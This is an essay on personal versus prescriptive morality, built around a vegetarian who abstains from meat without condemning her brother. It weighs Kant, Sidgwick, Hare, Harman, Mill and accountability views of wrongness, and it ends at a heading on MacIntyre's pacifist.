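# Personal and prescriptive morality: holding a moral value for oneself without requiring it of others

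## What does it mean to hold a moral value only for oneself?

A personal morality is a moral standard that someone takes as binding on herself but not on other people. Prescriptive morality, by contrast, consists of the standards a person takes as binding on everyone in the relevant circumstances. Most people's rule against murder is prescriptive, because they think murderers do wrong whatever the murderers themselves think. The usual example of a personal morality is a vegetarian who refuses meat because animals suffer, but who does not think her brother does wrong when he orders a steak.

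Some pacifists talk this way about war, and some people who give away much of their income talk this way about money. The position puzzles philosophers because moral judgments normally seem to carry over from one person to the next. If the suffering of animals is a reason for her to abstain, it seems to be a reason for her brother too. Universalizability is the requirement that anyone who judges one case must judge every relevantly similar case the same way. But we can't tell from her sentence alone what she thinks about her brother, so it helps to sort out what she might mean.

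### Four questions in one remark

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "expect", which can mean predict, demand, or hold to account. Her remark leaves at least four questions open. Does the standard she keeps apply to her brother? May anyone blame him if he falls short of it? Should she tell him what she thinks? Should anyone, whether a parliament or a host planning a dinner, make him comply?

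Only the question of whether the standard applies to him concerns scope, the set of people to whom a moral judgment applies. She can answer no to all the other questions and still think that he does wrong. A good excuse removes blame without making the act right. For example, a man who never had a chance to learn how farmers keep broiler chickens may do wrong in buying one and still not deserve blame. Someone can think that a colleague treats his wife badly and also think it is none of her business to say so. Many people who think adultery is wrong do not want the police involved.

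Judging that other people act wrongly is different from insisting that they stop, but the two are easily confused. In 2011 a reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked why someone who believes that eating animals is wrong should hold back from criticizing people who do it. The reader argued that it would be ridiculous to think murder wrong but call this a personal view and not insist that others abstain. It would be, but a person who said this would still judge murder wrong no matter who committed it. A vegetarian with a personal morality doesn't judge that other people do wrong by eating meat, and whether she can consistently hold that position is a separate question.

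The philosopher who replied, Nahmias (2011), agreed with the reader that someone with arguments against eating meat ought to offer them to others. He described himself as a half-hearted vegetarian who tries to avoid factory-farmed meat but makes less effort than he should to persuade other people. A dinner guest who heard no criticism from him might easily assume, wrongly, that he holds this value only for himself.

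At least six people could say the vegetarian's sentence word for word:

- One avoids meat for the sake of her health.
- One thinks that everyone who eats meat does wrong, and keeps quiet about it.
- One is unsure whether eating meat is wrong and would rather not risk it.
- One thinks that abstaining is better, but that nobody has to do it.
- One has made a vow.
- One follows an ideal of her own, a picture of a good life that others may reject without doing wrong.

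The woman who is thinking of her health is not applying a moral standard. The one who keeps quiet has a prescriptive morality but is too polite, or possibly too nervous, to voice it. The unsure one has not settled whether the standard would apply only to her. She might well add that if eating meat is wrong, it is wrong for her brother too.

The woman who thinks abstaining is better but optional is harder to classify. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning morally good but not required. Her standard applies to everyone, but it does not strictly require anyone, herself included, to abstain. The women with the vow and the ideal come closest to the definition of a personal morality. Each thinks that she herself must not eat meat, for a reason that does not obviously extend to anyone else.

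Considering a lapse helps to tell them apart. Suppose each eats a sausage at a party. One worries about her cholesterol, another has broken her word, and the silent critic has done what she privately faults the other guests for doing.

### Taste, tolerance and law

A vegetarian may not mind if other people eat meat, just as someone who hates olives doesn't mind if other people eat them. But if the olive hater comes to like olives, he has no reason left to avoid them, whereas a vegetarian who starts to crave bacon still thinks she shouldn't eat it. The American philosopher William Frankena proposed two formal conditions for having a morality that help explain the difference, since a dislike of olives meets neither. As Bloomfield (2019) sets them out in *Moral Point of View*, a person has a morality if she has a guide to action that prescribes what ought to be the case and that she treats as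 final, with authority over her other concerns.

Philippa Foot, a British philosopher, argued that not just anything can be an ultimate moral principle. Nobody could hold, as such a principle, that people should clasp their hands three times an hour, unless some background gave the clasping a point. The vegetarian's value meets this condition, since plenty of people who eat meat can see why the suffering of animals might matter morally. This is also why we need to explain her not requiring others to give up meat, when we don't need to explain the olive-hater's not requiring others to give up olives.

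Tolerance is closer to holding a moral value only for oneself. According to Rainer Forst's *Toleration*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a tolerant person objects to a practice as wrong or bad, has reasons for accepting it that outweigh the objection in the circumstances, and would stop accepting it beyond some limit. Without the objection, Forst writes, the attitude is indifference or affirmation. By this analysis, the vegetarian who silently condemns her brother is tolerant, but a vegetarian who sees nothing objectionable in his dinner is not.

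But Forst's condition covers what is bad as well as what is wrong, which leaves room for a case in between. A vegetarian may think it bad that an animal suffered for her brother's steak without thinking that he was wrong to eat it. She then has something to tolerate even though her standard does not apply to him.

Opposition to a legal ban is easier to separate from personal morality, because it concerns only whether officials should enforce a written rule with penalties. A person might oppose a ban on eating meat because of its cost, its intrusion on privacy or her distrust of the police, whether or not she thinks meat-eaters do wrong. Conversely, a vegetarian who makes no moral demand on her brother might still vote for a tax on beef because of the climate.

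### Relativism

The vegetarian's remark can also sound like moral relativism. Philosophers mostly discuss relativism as a claim about truth or justification, in which a judgment such as "polygamy is wrong" is true or false only relative to the standards of some person or group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes two versions by whose standards count. Appraiser relativism uses the standards of whoever makes the judgment, while agent relativism uses the standards of the person being judged.

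Appraiser relativism does not change whom a moral judgment applies to. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Gilbert Harman, a prominent defender of relativism, imagines Jack, who has a vegetarian moral framework, and Jill, who does not. Jack says that eating meat is morally wrong, Jill says that it isn't, and Harman counts both judgments as true, each in relation to the speaker's own framework. But he describes Jack as an absolutist, someone who thinks that a single morality applies to everyone. Jack's judgment therefore condemns all meat-eaters, including Jill, and counting it as true in relation to his framework does not exempt her.

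Agent relativism bears on scope, since it makes the demands on a person depend on something about that person. *A 'Parallel Arguments' Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism* points out that neither agent nor appraiser relativism entails the other, though Harman's own theory has elements of both. Harman first set out his theory in a 1975 paper, published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman, 2015). The paper is concerned with what he calls inner judgments, such as the judgment that someone ought to do a thing or was wrong to do it. A speaker who makes one implies that the agent has reasons to act accordingly, and Harman assumes that these reasons must come from the agent's own goals, desires or intentions.

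Harman gives the example of a contented employee of a murder syndicate who was raised to honour the "family" and despise everyone else. Other people can call this man a criminal and an enemy, and say that it is terrible that such killings happen. But according to Harman, they misuse language if they say that it is wrong *of him* to kill, because their moral considerations do not move him. Many philosophers hold instead that a moral judgment can apply to a person whether or not it moves him.

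For Harman, the relevant reasons come from an implicit agreement in which each member of a group intends to keep to certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. At the end of the paper he considers a group with one member, who can make inner judgments only about himself. Harman thinks that some pacifists are in this position. They hold that it would be wrong for them to take part in killing. They decline to say that others do wrong in taking part, but they are quite willing to say that it is bad that others do. Harman treats the existence of such pacifists as further confirmation of relativism.

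These pacifists seem to be fairly weak confirmation of Harman's theory. A theory of moral judgment has to make some sense of people who talk this way, and Harman's does. But one could also understand such a pacifist as having made a vow or as following an ideal, without concluding that the syndicate's killer does no wrong.

The vegetarian also doesn't need Harman's explanation of why her brother is exempt. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) argues from the principle that a moral demand applies to a person only if he accepts it, or fails to accept it only through ignorance of the facts, a failure to think something through, or a defect such as irrationality. He suggests, for example, that a demand not to inflict needless suffering on animals plausibly applies to typical middle-class Americans but not to typical Hopi, who do not accept so strong a demand, according to Richard Brandt's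 study of Hopi ethics. He likewise suggests that the demand not to kill does not apply to professional criminals.

A vegetarian with a personal morality can reject all of this. She may think murder is wrong for everyone, including people who see no objection to it. Her brother may care about animals as much as she does. She limits the scope of one standard, and the rest of her morality may be as prescriptive as anyone's.

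Harman's definition of relativism also excludes some familiar differences between people. Two people are under different moral demands in his sense only if no more basic demand on both of them explains the difference. If one woman must pay a friend ten dollars because she borrowed it, and another woman borrowed nothing and need not pay, a rule about repaying debts covers them both. The vegetarian who has made a vow seems more like the borrower than like Harman's criminals, because a rule about keeping vows could explain why the vegetarian must avoid meat and others need not.

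Relativism does not logically imply tolerance either. If the truth of moral judgments varies between societies, the judgment that people ought to be tolerant may be true in some societies and false in others. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism reports some psychological evidence that people who accept relativism are more tolerant.

### Two senses of "morality"

Whether a standard that binds only one person counts as a morality depends partly on which of two senses the word has. Joshua Gert and Bernard Gert distinguish these senses in *The Definition of Morality*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the descriptive sense, "morality" refers to a code of conduct that a society or group endorses, or that an individual accepts for her own behaviour. In the normative sense, it refers to the code that all rational people would endorse under specified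 conditions. A historian who writes about the morality of the Greeks uses the word descriptively and need not approve of that morality, while someone who says that morality forbids slavery, whatever the Greeks thought, uses it normatively.

Personal moralities exist in the descriptive sense. We can speak of one person's morality just as we speak of the morality of the Greeks, and Gert and Gert add that a morality in this sense may not be universalizable in any significant way. Wong, in *Morality, Definition of*, lists features that people commonly attribute to morality, and the vegetarian's standard has several of them. It is prescriptive, since it directs her actions rather than merely describing them, and it concerns harm. However, it does not appear to be universalizable.

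The normative sense of morality leaves much less room for a value held only for oneself. Gert and Gert suggest that a rational person cannot quit morality in this sense the way one can quit a game. The vegetarian's brother never joined her system, and she does not think he had to. Philosophers who debate the ethics of meat usually use the normative sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism* defines moral vegetarianism as the view that eating meat is wrong, and "moral omnivorism" as the view that it is permissible. A woman who refuses meat on moral grounds but thinks her brother may eat it fits neither view neatly.

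The descriptive sense therefore doesn't resolve the difficulty for someone who holds a moral value only for herself. A psychologist can truthfully report that she has a moral code that only she accepts. But when she looks at a menu and thinks "I mustn't", she is making a judgment she takes to be correct, not describing her code, and someone can still ask how that judgment could be correct about her but not about another person.

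### Being willing for others to follow

Gert and Gert hold that a person who adopts a moral code for his own use need not require anyone else to adopt it. He may choose a very demanding code, believe that most people would find it too difficult, and regard those who do not adopt it as less good than himself but not as immoral. Even in the descriptive sense of "morality", however, his guide to behaviour counts as a morality only if he would be willing for others to follow it.

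The vegetarian passes this test easily, since she would be pleased if her brother gave up meat. Suppose instead that she abstains because it makes her the interesting one at the table, and that she would be put out if the whole family joined her. She would eat the same meals and still say that she doesn't expect others to do so. The proviso excludes her, and this seems right, because her vegetarianism is a way of standing out rather than a moral value.

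Bloomfield describes a case where the exclusion is more contentious. An ethical egoist thinks that each person ought to pursue his own interest. Bloomfield's "ethical solipsist" thinks that *he* ought always to pursue his own interest, and would like everyone else to be fair and altruistic because that makes them easier to exploit. The solipsist has no morality under the Gerts' condition. Bloomfield thinks the solipsist clearly has one in the descriptive sense, though a despicable one, because he lives by a rule. In Bloomfield's view, excluding him by requiring universalizability brings a substantive moral principle into what was meant to be a neutral definition. One could say much the same about requiring willingness. The dispute makes no difference to the vegetarian, who has a morality on either view.

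The word "others" in the proviso can be read in two ways. A doctor might feel morally bound to spend her career in war zones without thinking that her colleagues must do the same. She would welcome any colleague who joined her, but she would not want every doctor to join her, since that would leave hospitals at home without doctors. If the proviso requires her to be willing for everyone to follow her code at once, she fails it, yet it is hard to believe that her sense of duty is not a moral one. The proviso could instead require only that she be willing for any given person to follow her code. This second reading seems better, because the doctor passes and the solipsist still fails, since each convert would leave him with one person fewer to exploit.

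Gert and Gert add that "follow" has to mean "follow successfully". A person might be glad for others to live by her code but not want them to try, because she expects them to do it badly. The vegetarian, who plans her meals carefully, may hope that her teenage niece doesn't give up meat if the niece would then eat mostly crisps.

This willingness is much weaker than universalizability. The vegetarian can be willing for her brother to give up meat without judging that he must. But her reason was the suffering of animals, and that reason applies as much to his steak as to the one she refuses.

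## Why are moral judgments usually taken to bind everyone?

Two separate arguments lead from "I ought not to eat meat" to "you ought not to eat meat". The first is that if a vegetarian's reason for abstaining also applies to her brother, consistency requires her to judge his case the way she judges her own. The second is that to call an act wrong is to say that people who do it without an excuse deserve blame, so a person who would never blame anybody else for eating meat may not really think it wrong. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other, so a defender of personal morality needs to answer both.

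### Kant on maxims and laws

The vegetarian's standard seems to be what Immanuel Kant called a maxim, a principle that the person acting on it regards as valid only for his own will. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant distinguishes maxims from practical laws, which the person recognizes as valid for the will of every rational being. His example of a maxim is a man's rule never to let an injury pass unavenged. The man can see that this is only his own rule. Kant thinks it would contradict itself as a rule for everyone, presumably because each act of revenge would be a new injury for somebody else to avenge.

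The vegetarian could say that abstaining from meat is her maxim, but Kant denies that maxims are imperatives. A maxim is a principle a person has adopted, and adopting a principle is not the same as being bound by it. Even some imperatives hold only for people with certain aims. A young man may be well advised to work hard and save so that he won't be poor in old age, but the advice lapses if he expects money from elsewhere or doesn't expect to grow old. Kant thinks that a moral requirement can't lapse in this way and has to hold regardless of the contingent conditions that distinguish one rational being from another.

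For Kant, a principle that rests on what happens to please or pain a particular person can serve as that person's maxim, but it is not a law "even to him". Suppose the vegetarian refuses meat only because the thought of abattoirs upsets her. Her brother isn't upset, so he is exempt. But she is under no moral requirement either, and could eat meat if she got used to the thought. If instead she thinks she mustn't eat it however she feels, Kant would say she is thinking of a law. Kant has no category for a moral law that binds only one person, so this law would hold for her brother too.

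This is a difficulty for the vegetarian only if moral requirements do not depend on anything that distinguishes one person from another. She will reject this premise if she thinks that her character or history can place moral requirements on her. A weaker argument does not rely on this premise.

### Sidgwick's principle

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick accepts that an act can be right for one person and wrong for another, because people's natures and circumstances differ. But he thinks we cannot accept unexplained differences in ethics as we do in physics. If we ask why one region of space contains more matter than the region next to it, a physicist can only point to an earlier arrangement of matter, which needs explaining just as much. To judge an act right for A and wrong for B, Sidgwick thinks, we must find some difference between them or their circumstances, beyond their being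 two different people, that is a reasonable ground for a difference in their duties.

If it is wrong for the vegetarian to eat the steak, it is also wrong for her brother to eat it, unless she can point to a relevant difference in him or his situation. His being anaemic and unable to tolerate iron tablets might be such a difference, but his merely being someone else is not.

This principle is easily confused with another of Sidgwick's claims, that if an act really is right, every rational being who judges truly will judge it to be right. That claim is about who must agree with a judgment, not whom the judgment applies to. The vegetarian can accept it and still exempt her brother. She would say that anyone who thought clearly about it, including her brother, would agree that *she* must not eat meat.

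Sidgwick's principle also differs from the question "What if everybody did that?" The doctor who feels bound to work in war zones can accept the principle without wanting every doctor to go at once. It commits her only to the judgment that any doctor in her present position, with the same skills and the same ties at home, ought to go too, though this may still be more than she meant to say.

Sidgwick recommends the principle as a protection against wishful thinking. A man who badly wants to do something can easily persuade himself that he ought to, and the illusion often disappears when he asks whether he would think it right for somebody else. If the vegetarian is inconsistent, she is inconsistent in the opposite way from a hypocrite, because she applies to herself a rule from which she excuses others. Most of us find this much more likeable than hypocrisy and may be slow to object to it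 for that reason, but it still leaves the difference between her and others unexplained.

However, the principle can't show the vegetarian whether eating meat is wrong. She could make her judgments consistent either by condemning her brother or by deciding that she may eat meat too. Later in the book, Sidgwick calls the principle self-evident, but says that strictly speaking it only puts the burden of proof on a person who treats someone else in a way he would complain about if it were done to him. He also thinks Kant expected too much from a test of this kind. Nearly all conscientious people, he says, could sincerely will that everyone adopt their maxims, so a thoughtful vegetarian and a thoughtful meat-eater could both pass the test and still disagree about what to do.

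The British philosopher Peter Winch later denied that a person who judges what he himself must do is always committed to the same judgment about others. Between Sidgwick and Winch, most of the debate concerned a stronger theory than Sidgwick's.

### Hare's universal prescriptivism

R. M. Hare argued that the step from "I ought" to "you ought" follows from the meaning of moral words. He called his theory universal prescriptivism because he held that moral judgments are both universalizable and prescriptive. To make a prescriptive judgment is to tell someone what to do, not merely to describe something.

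According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare called a statement prescriptive if it entails at least one imperative, if necessary with the help of factual statements. For example, "Tom ought to apologize" entails "Let Tom apologize". On his account, anyone who sincerely assents to this judgment has an overriding desire that Tom apologize. If the judgment is about oneself and the act seems possible, the desire amounts to an intention to do it.

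*Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* (Coetzee, 1992) states universalizability in terms of reasons. If I accept that I ought to do something for a certain reason, I am committed to the view that it would be a reason for anyone in relevantly similar circumstances. Hare is claiming only that I am committed to this view, not that other people actually have the reason.

To formalize the vegetarian's case, let v be the vegetarian and b her brother. Let O(x) mean "x ought not to eat meat", and let !(x) be the imperative "Let x not eat meat". Let F(x) stand for the facts about x that she thinks settle the matter. Suppose these are that x can eat well without meat and that animals would suffer for the meat x ate.

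1. O(v), because F(v).
2. For every person x, if F(x), then O(x).
3. F(b).
4. Therefore O(b).
5. Therefore !(b).

Line 1 is her judgment about herself and her reason for it. Line 2 is the principle that universalizability commits her to, as long as F includes everything she counts as relevant. Line 3 is a fact about her brother, who lives near a good greengrocer. Line 4 applies the principle to him, and line 5 states the imperative that Hare finds in every "ought", so her judgment about her own dinner leads her to prescribe her brother's too.

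Hare groups a person's own intentions with commands and advice, so someone can prescribe in his sense without saying anything aloud. The vegetarian could accept all five lines and keep quiet at the table, but she would no longer have a personal morality, because she would judge that her brother ought not to eat meat.

The step to line 5 is the most doubtful. People often think they ought to do something without doing it or even trying to, which is hard to explain if judging that one ought to act involves an overriding desire to do so. Hare's first reply was that such people are psychologically unable to act, or are using "ought" in a weakened sense. It seems even easier to judge that someone *else* ought to do something without much wanting him to. But rejecting line 5 does not help the vegetarian, because it leaves line 4, the judgment that her brother ought not to eat meat. Sidgwick would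 accept line 4 without any theory about imperatives.

A well-known objection to Hare leads to a similar conclusion. The brother might say, "If it's wrong for you to eat meat, then it's wrong for me." As Peter Geach pointed out in 1965, an imperative makes no sense in the if-clause of that sentence, so it is unclear how the meaning of "wrong" could consist in an imperative. Building on Hare's work, John Eriksson proposes that someone who calls an act wrong has in mind some feature that makes it wrong, and that the brother's conditional holds because his act has that feature too. If this is correct, the judgment applies to both people because their acts share the feature, whether or not moral judgments are imperatives.

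She could also take back line 1. In Hare's example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to imprison their debtors. If B just decides to have A imprisoned, there may be nothing to say to him. But if B says that he *ought* to have A imprisoned, he commits himself to a principle by which C may imprison him. Similarly, a vegetarian who says only "I'm not going to eat meat" commits herself to nothing about anyone else. Hare always allowed that people could escape the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgments. She would be giving up a good deal, though, because she thinks that she mustn't eat meat, not merely that she won't.

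One argument for universalizability draws on an example from Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952), which Coetzee discusses. We can say of two otherwise identical paintings that one is signed and the other isn't, but we can't say that one is good and the other isn't, because a difference in value needs some other difference to explain it. This is plausible, but Coetzee argues that it doesn't fully establish universalizability. Consistency requires only that we judge similar cases alike, not that we be able to describe the relevant similarities without mentioning particular individuals.

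Hare gets that stronger requirement from the meaning of the word "moral". Suppose someone defends a credit squeeze because it improved Great Britain's balance of payments, but denies that the same effect would justify a squeeze in any other country. Hare accepts this as a reason, but not as a moral one, because it depends on a reference to a particular country. If that is just what "moral" means, the vegetarian could give up the word and say she has a rule that feels like a moral rule and governs her life like one, but doesn't extend to her brother. Wong observes that definitions of morality vary, and that this undermines arguments that take one of them for granted. Non-moral principles can be universal too. Coetzee's example is that one ought always to plant ericas in acid soil, a principle that mentions no individuals and has nothing to do with morality.

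Sidgwick's argument is therefore harder for her to avoid than Hare's. She can avoid Hare's fairly easily by giving up a word, but to reject Sidgwick's principle she has to say that she must not eat meat, that her brother may, and that nothing about either of them explains why.

### Universal principles that fit few people

A principle can apply to everyone in Hare's sense and still require something of very few people. Hare separated two contrasts that philosophers had often confused. A universal principle refers to no particular individuals, while a singular one does. A general principle covers a wide class of people or acts, while a specific one covers a narrow class, and this difference is a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Hare illustrates this with three rules, all of them universal. A rule against ever lying is very general, a rule against lying when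 giving evidence is more specific, and a rule against lying when giving sworn evidence is more specific still.

The vegetarian could hold that anyone who grew up on a pig farm, can afford other food, digests beans without trouble and has no one else's meals to consider ought not to eat pork. This principle names no particular person. If she were the only person who fit the description, it would bind only her in practice, but it would still be universal, because it would apply to a second person as soon as there was one. She would have to admit that it would bind anyone exactly like her.

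Anyone can cheat by writing a universal principle so detailed that it applies only to other people, and the rule against names in principles does not prevent this. Hare's remedy was to ask whether a person could sincerely prescribe the principle for every position he might occupy. Even if B has no creditors, a principle that allows him to imprison A implies that he should go to prison if he is ever in A's situation, and he is unlikely to be able to accept that. In 1963 Hare conceded that a "fanatic", someone who puts an impersonal ideal above his own interests, could escape this argument, and he later tried to fix this problem.

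The remedy works poorly on the vegetarian if we consider only her and her brother. She is not seeking any advantage over him. When she imagines herself in his place, she finds that she is allowed to eat steak, which she has little reason to dread.

The vegetarian and her brother aren't the only ones affected by what he eats. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare held that someone deciding what to prescribe must give equal weight to the preferences of everyone the principle would affect, as though they were her own. He also held that nothing about the word "I" requires its user to be human. He thought he could even consider situations in which he was a stove or a tree, but saw no point in it, since he couldn't care what happened to him as a stove. A pig can care what happens to it, so if the vegetarian has to ask whether she could accept her brother's dinner from the pig's position, she will find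 it much harder to exempt him from her principle.

By this point, however, Hare is defending a form of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. Many critics doubted that anyone could derive this from the meaning of "ought". A vegetarian can accept that similar cases need similar judgments without accepting utilitarianism. Hare himself came to eat almost no meat, though he said this was more because of gardening than argument.

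### Which differences between people are relevant?

Neither Sidgwick nor Hare lists the differences that can excuse one person from another's duty. Some are uncontroversial, such as having an illness that makes meat necessary or living where no other food is for sale. These could exempt the vegetarian's brother only if one of them applied to him. Exempting him for such a reason would bring her no closer to a personal morality, because she would still be applying one standard to everybody and getting different results.

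Other differences are harder to assess. She may have made a vow, be devoted to an ideal of life he does not share, or simply have a different character. If features like these count, the principle behind her judgment can be universal and still exempt most people. The dispute is then about whether the feature is a reasonable ground for a difference in duty, not about universalizability.

The vegetarian might suggest that the relevant difference is that she believes eating meat is wrong and her brother doesn't. Her principle would then be that anyone who believes eating meat is wrong ought not to eat it, which is universal but doesn't apply to him. This suggestion has some merit. Sidgwick says that no act can be entirely right if the person doing it believes it to be wrong. He calls such an act subjectively wrong, even if it is in fact right. If the vegetarian and her brother both eat sausages,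 only she acts against her conscience.

But her belief can't have been her original reason for abstaining. Sidgwick points out that a person deciding what she ought to do cannot distinguish what she believes to be right from what is right. When she asks herself whether to eat the sausage, she considers how the pig lived, and "I believe it's wrong" is her conclusion, not one of her reasons for reaching it. If her belief were the only difference between her and him, she would have to regard it as true of her sausage and false of his, even though both came from the same pig.

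### Wrongness and deserved blame

The argument from blame begins with the difference between doing wrong and doing less than the best. Nobody does wrong merely by failing to be a saint. John Stuart Mill explained this difference in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that we call an act wrong only if we mean that the person who did it ought to be punished in some way. If the law doesn't punish him, other people's opinion should, and if their opinion doesn't, his own conscience should. In *What makes a judgement a moral judgement*, Hooker (2017) treats Mill's passage as the classic source of the idea.

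Mill compares a duty to a debt, which others may exact from the person who owes it. A creditor might choose not to collect a debt because doing so would end a friendship, but the friend would still owe the money. Zimmerman (2022), in *Bain's Theory of Moral Judgment and the Development of Mill's Utilitarianism*, takes Mill to mean that an act is immoral if the person who did it would have no right to complain about being punished, even when punishing him would do no good. Similarly, a vegetarian who says nothing about her brother's eating meat because it would spoil the evening may still think he has a duty not to eat it. Her morality is personal only if she thinks he has no such duty, so that he could fairly complain if anyone reproached him.

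Suppose a woman would feel guilty if she ate a sausage, and thinks she would deserve to, but would not blame her brother or anyone else for eating one. Mill links wrongness to deserving punishment, and he allows a guilty conscience to be the only punishment. She can therefore count as judging her own act wrong without judging her brother's wrong. To show that she must also think he deserves reproach, we would have to add that his case is like hers, and so rely again on Sidgwick's principle.

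The philosopher Stephen Darwall has developed Mill's idea into the accountability view, which defines wrongness in terms of blame. In *Moral Psychology as Accountability*, Dill and Darwall hold that it is a conceptual truth that an act is wrong if and only if anyone, including the agent, could justifiably blame the agent for doing it without excuse. On this view, a moral obligation is something we may demand of one another.

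Dill and Darwall argue for this with an example. A utilitarian thinks that a woman is obliged to do whatever has the best results, even at the risk of her life. A critic agrees that this would be the morally best thing to do, but thinks that nobody could reasonably require it of her. The two agree about what she has most moral reason to do, but their disagreement about whether she is obliged to do it still makes sense, so an obligation must be more than a strong moral reason. Dill and Darwall conclude that the extra element is accountability, since the two disagree about whether she would deserve blame for refusing.

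This lets the vegetarian say that her brother has good moral reasons to give up meat, perhaps better than his reasons for eating it, but that nobody is entitled to demand it of him. She can't so easily explain why her own case should be different. If the suffering of animals gives him a reason but not an obligation, it presumably does the same for her, so she does something good by abstaining but would do nothing wrong by eating meat.

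The vegetarian's guilt creates another complication. For Dill and Darwall, someone who blames another person presses a demand on him, and someone who feels guilty accepts that such a demand on herself is legitimate. If the vegetarian's guilt is appropriate, then *anyone* may blame her for eating the sausage, including her brother. Some vegetarians might accept this, as a person who has made a public promise might. Others would say that it is nobody else's business. If they are right, Dill and Darwall would say either that what she feels is not guilt or that her guilt is a mistake. They contrast guilt with shame, in which a person takes on the contempt that others might feel for her. She may be ashamed of having fallen below her own standard, but this would not imply that anyone could demand that she keep to it.

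Allan Gibbard, another American philosopher, also defines wrongness in terms of guilt, but he adds anger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the definition of morality describes his view that moral judgments express acceptance of norms for feeling these emotions. Roughly, to think that an act is wrong is to accept norms by which it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry with her. The judgment depends on accepting the norms, not on having the feelings. A man from a strict family who feels guilty whenever he dances, but thinks the feeling ridiculous, does not judge that dancing is wrong.

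If the vegetarian regards her guilt in the same way, she doesn't think that eating meat is wrong, even for her. If she thinks that her guilt would make sense but that nobody's anger at her would, she accepts only half of what Gibbard requires for a judgment of wrongness, so he has to classify her attitude as something else. He has a separate category for commitments that a person takes on for herself, which he calls existential commitments. If she thinks that both her guilt and other people's anger at her would make sense, she judges that it would be wrong for her to eat meat, but that doesn't yet settle whether she thinks it would be wrong for her brother.

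Any explanation of wrongness in these terms may be circular, because we may need the idea of wrongness to understand guilt. If guilt is just the painful feeling of having done wrong, we can't use it to say what "wrong" means. The same worry applies to blame if blaming someone means holding that he did wrong without excuse.

### Blame of oneself and blame of others

The accounts given so far connect a person's wrongdoing with blame of that person. Hooker extends the connection to other people. He writes that if I sincerely judge an action to be wrong, I accept that guilt would be appropriate if I did it and that indignation would be appropriate if others did it. "It" must mean a kind of action, such as eating meat, because nobody else can perform my particular act. On this reading, a woman does not judge that eating meat is wrong if she thinks guilt is appropriate when she eats it but indignation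 is inappropriate when anyone else does.

She can reply that she said only that eating meat would be wrong *for her*, not that it was wrong. The dispute is about whether there can be such a judgment, so Hooker's formulation rules out a personal morality without quite an argument against it.

Jesse Prinz, an American philosopher who defends moral relativism, applies a similar test to people's psychology. In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), he identifies moral attitudes with sentiments, or lasting dispositions to feel certain emotions. Someone has a moral rule against stealing only if she is disposed to feel guilt or shame when she steals, and anger or another emotion of blame when somebody else does. By this test, the vegetarian who would feel guilty about eating meat but would blame nobody else for it has no moral rule against it, however strict she is with herself.

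The test is harder to apply than it sounds. A vegetarian may fail to blame her brother for eating meat because she thinks he has an excuse, such as never having considered where his food comes from. A disposition to blame can also go unexercised for years. Dill and Darwall discuss the historical work of Kwame Anthony Appiah, who found that arguments against duelling, footbinding and slavery were familiar well before those practices ended. They suggest that people easily forget such arguments while everyone around them condones the practice, and mention eating meat as a possible modern parallel. A vegetarian surrounded by meat-eaters might feel no anger for that reason. If all but one of her friends gave up meat over the next ten years, she might blame the one who hadn't, and conclude that her standard had applied to everyone all along.

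Hooker does not think that every judgment of wrongness must involve blame. Some utilitarians hold that an act is wrong whenever another act would have had better results, and that blame is appropriate only when it has good results. A utilitarian vegetarian of this kind could think that her brother does wrong every evening by eating meat, and that it would be pointless to resent him for it. Her morality is prescriptive even though she blames nobody. Since we can recognize her view as a moral one, Hooker concludes that the meaning of "wrong" can't include a link with blame.

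Hooker adds that many moral judgments are not verdicts of wrongness. The judgment that an animal's pain counts against eating it is a moral one, but it does not commit anyone to blame. He proposes that a judgment is moral if it belongs to a group of judgments, some of which commit the person making them to guilt, resentment or indignation. By this looser criterion, the vegetarian's thoughts about pigs are moral even if she never blames her brother. But her thought that she *must not* eat pork still looks like a verdict of wrongness, and most moral theorists would expect blame to go with it.

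### From preference to demand

Hare and Darwall treat a judgment as either prescribing for other people or not. Other philosophers have treated the pressure we put on others as a matter of degree. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson suggested in *Ethics and Language* (1944) that "This is good" means roughly "I approve of this; do so as well". The speaker reports an attitude and invites the hearer to share it. Stevenson offered this only as a working model, and thought that a blunt imperative only crudely represented the subtler influence that moral words have on people.

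On Stevenson's model, a person making a moral judgment asks the hearer to share an attitude, not to act. If the vegetarian says "It would be wrong for me to eat meat", she is telling her brother to disapprove of *her* eating meat, which he can do while eating it himself. But she could also express her own attitude while hardly asking him to share it, because a person can press an attitude on others urgently, mildly or not at all. Hare objected that the model confuses what we do *in* saying something with what we do *by* saying it. If I advise you to stop smoking, I have given you advice even if it has no effect on you. The objection is a good one, but it leaves open how much a speaker is asking for.

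Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher in the same tradition, describes a staircase of attitudes in *Ruling Passions* (1998). It starts with mere likes and dislikes and rises to a settled aversion to some kind of conduct. Higher up, a person feels at one with others who share her aversion, and then wants to encourage more people to share it. Blackburn thinks that at that stage she is treating the matter as a public concern and something like a moral issue. Further up, she is hostile to people who don't share the aversion. Near the top, she is hostile even to those who share it but tolerate people who don't.

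Blackburn does not need to say at which step morality begins, so he can describe the vegetarian without first deciding whether her value is a moral one. She has more than a dislike of meat, since she would think worse of herself if she stopped caring about animals. She would be pleased if her brother came to feel the same way, but she isn't hostile to him because he doesn't. She is somewhere between disliking meat and demanding that others avoid it, and her position could change. If her brother began to mock their niece for refusing ham, she might find that she demands that he take the refusal seriously, even though she still doesn't demand that he refuse ham himself.

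## Can one person be morally bound when another in the same position is not?

Alasdair MacIntyre in 1957 and Peter Winch in 1965 each described someone who thinks he must do something that another person in the same position need not do. MacIntyre's example is a pacifist, and Winch's is a naval captain who has to decide whether to hang a sailor. If either example is coherent, the vegetarian may not have to choose between condemning her brother and eating meat herself.

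### MacIntyre's pacifist

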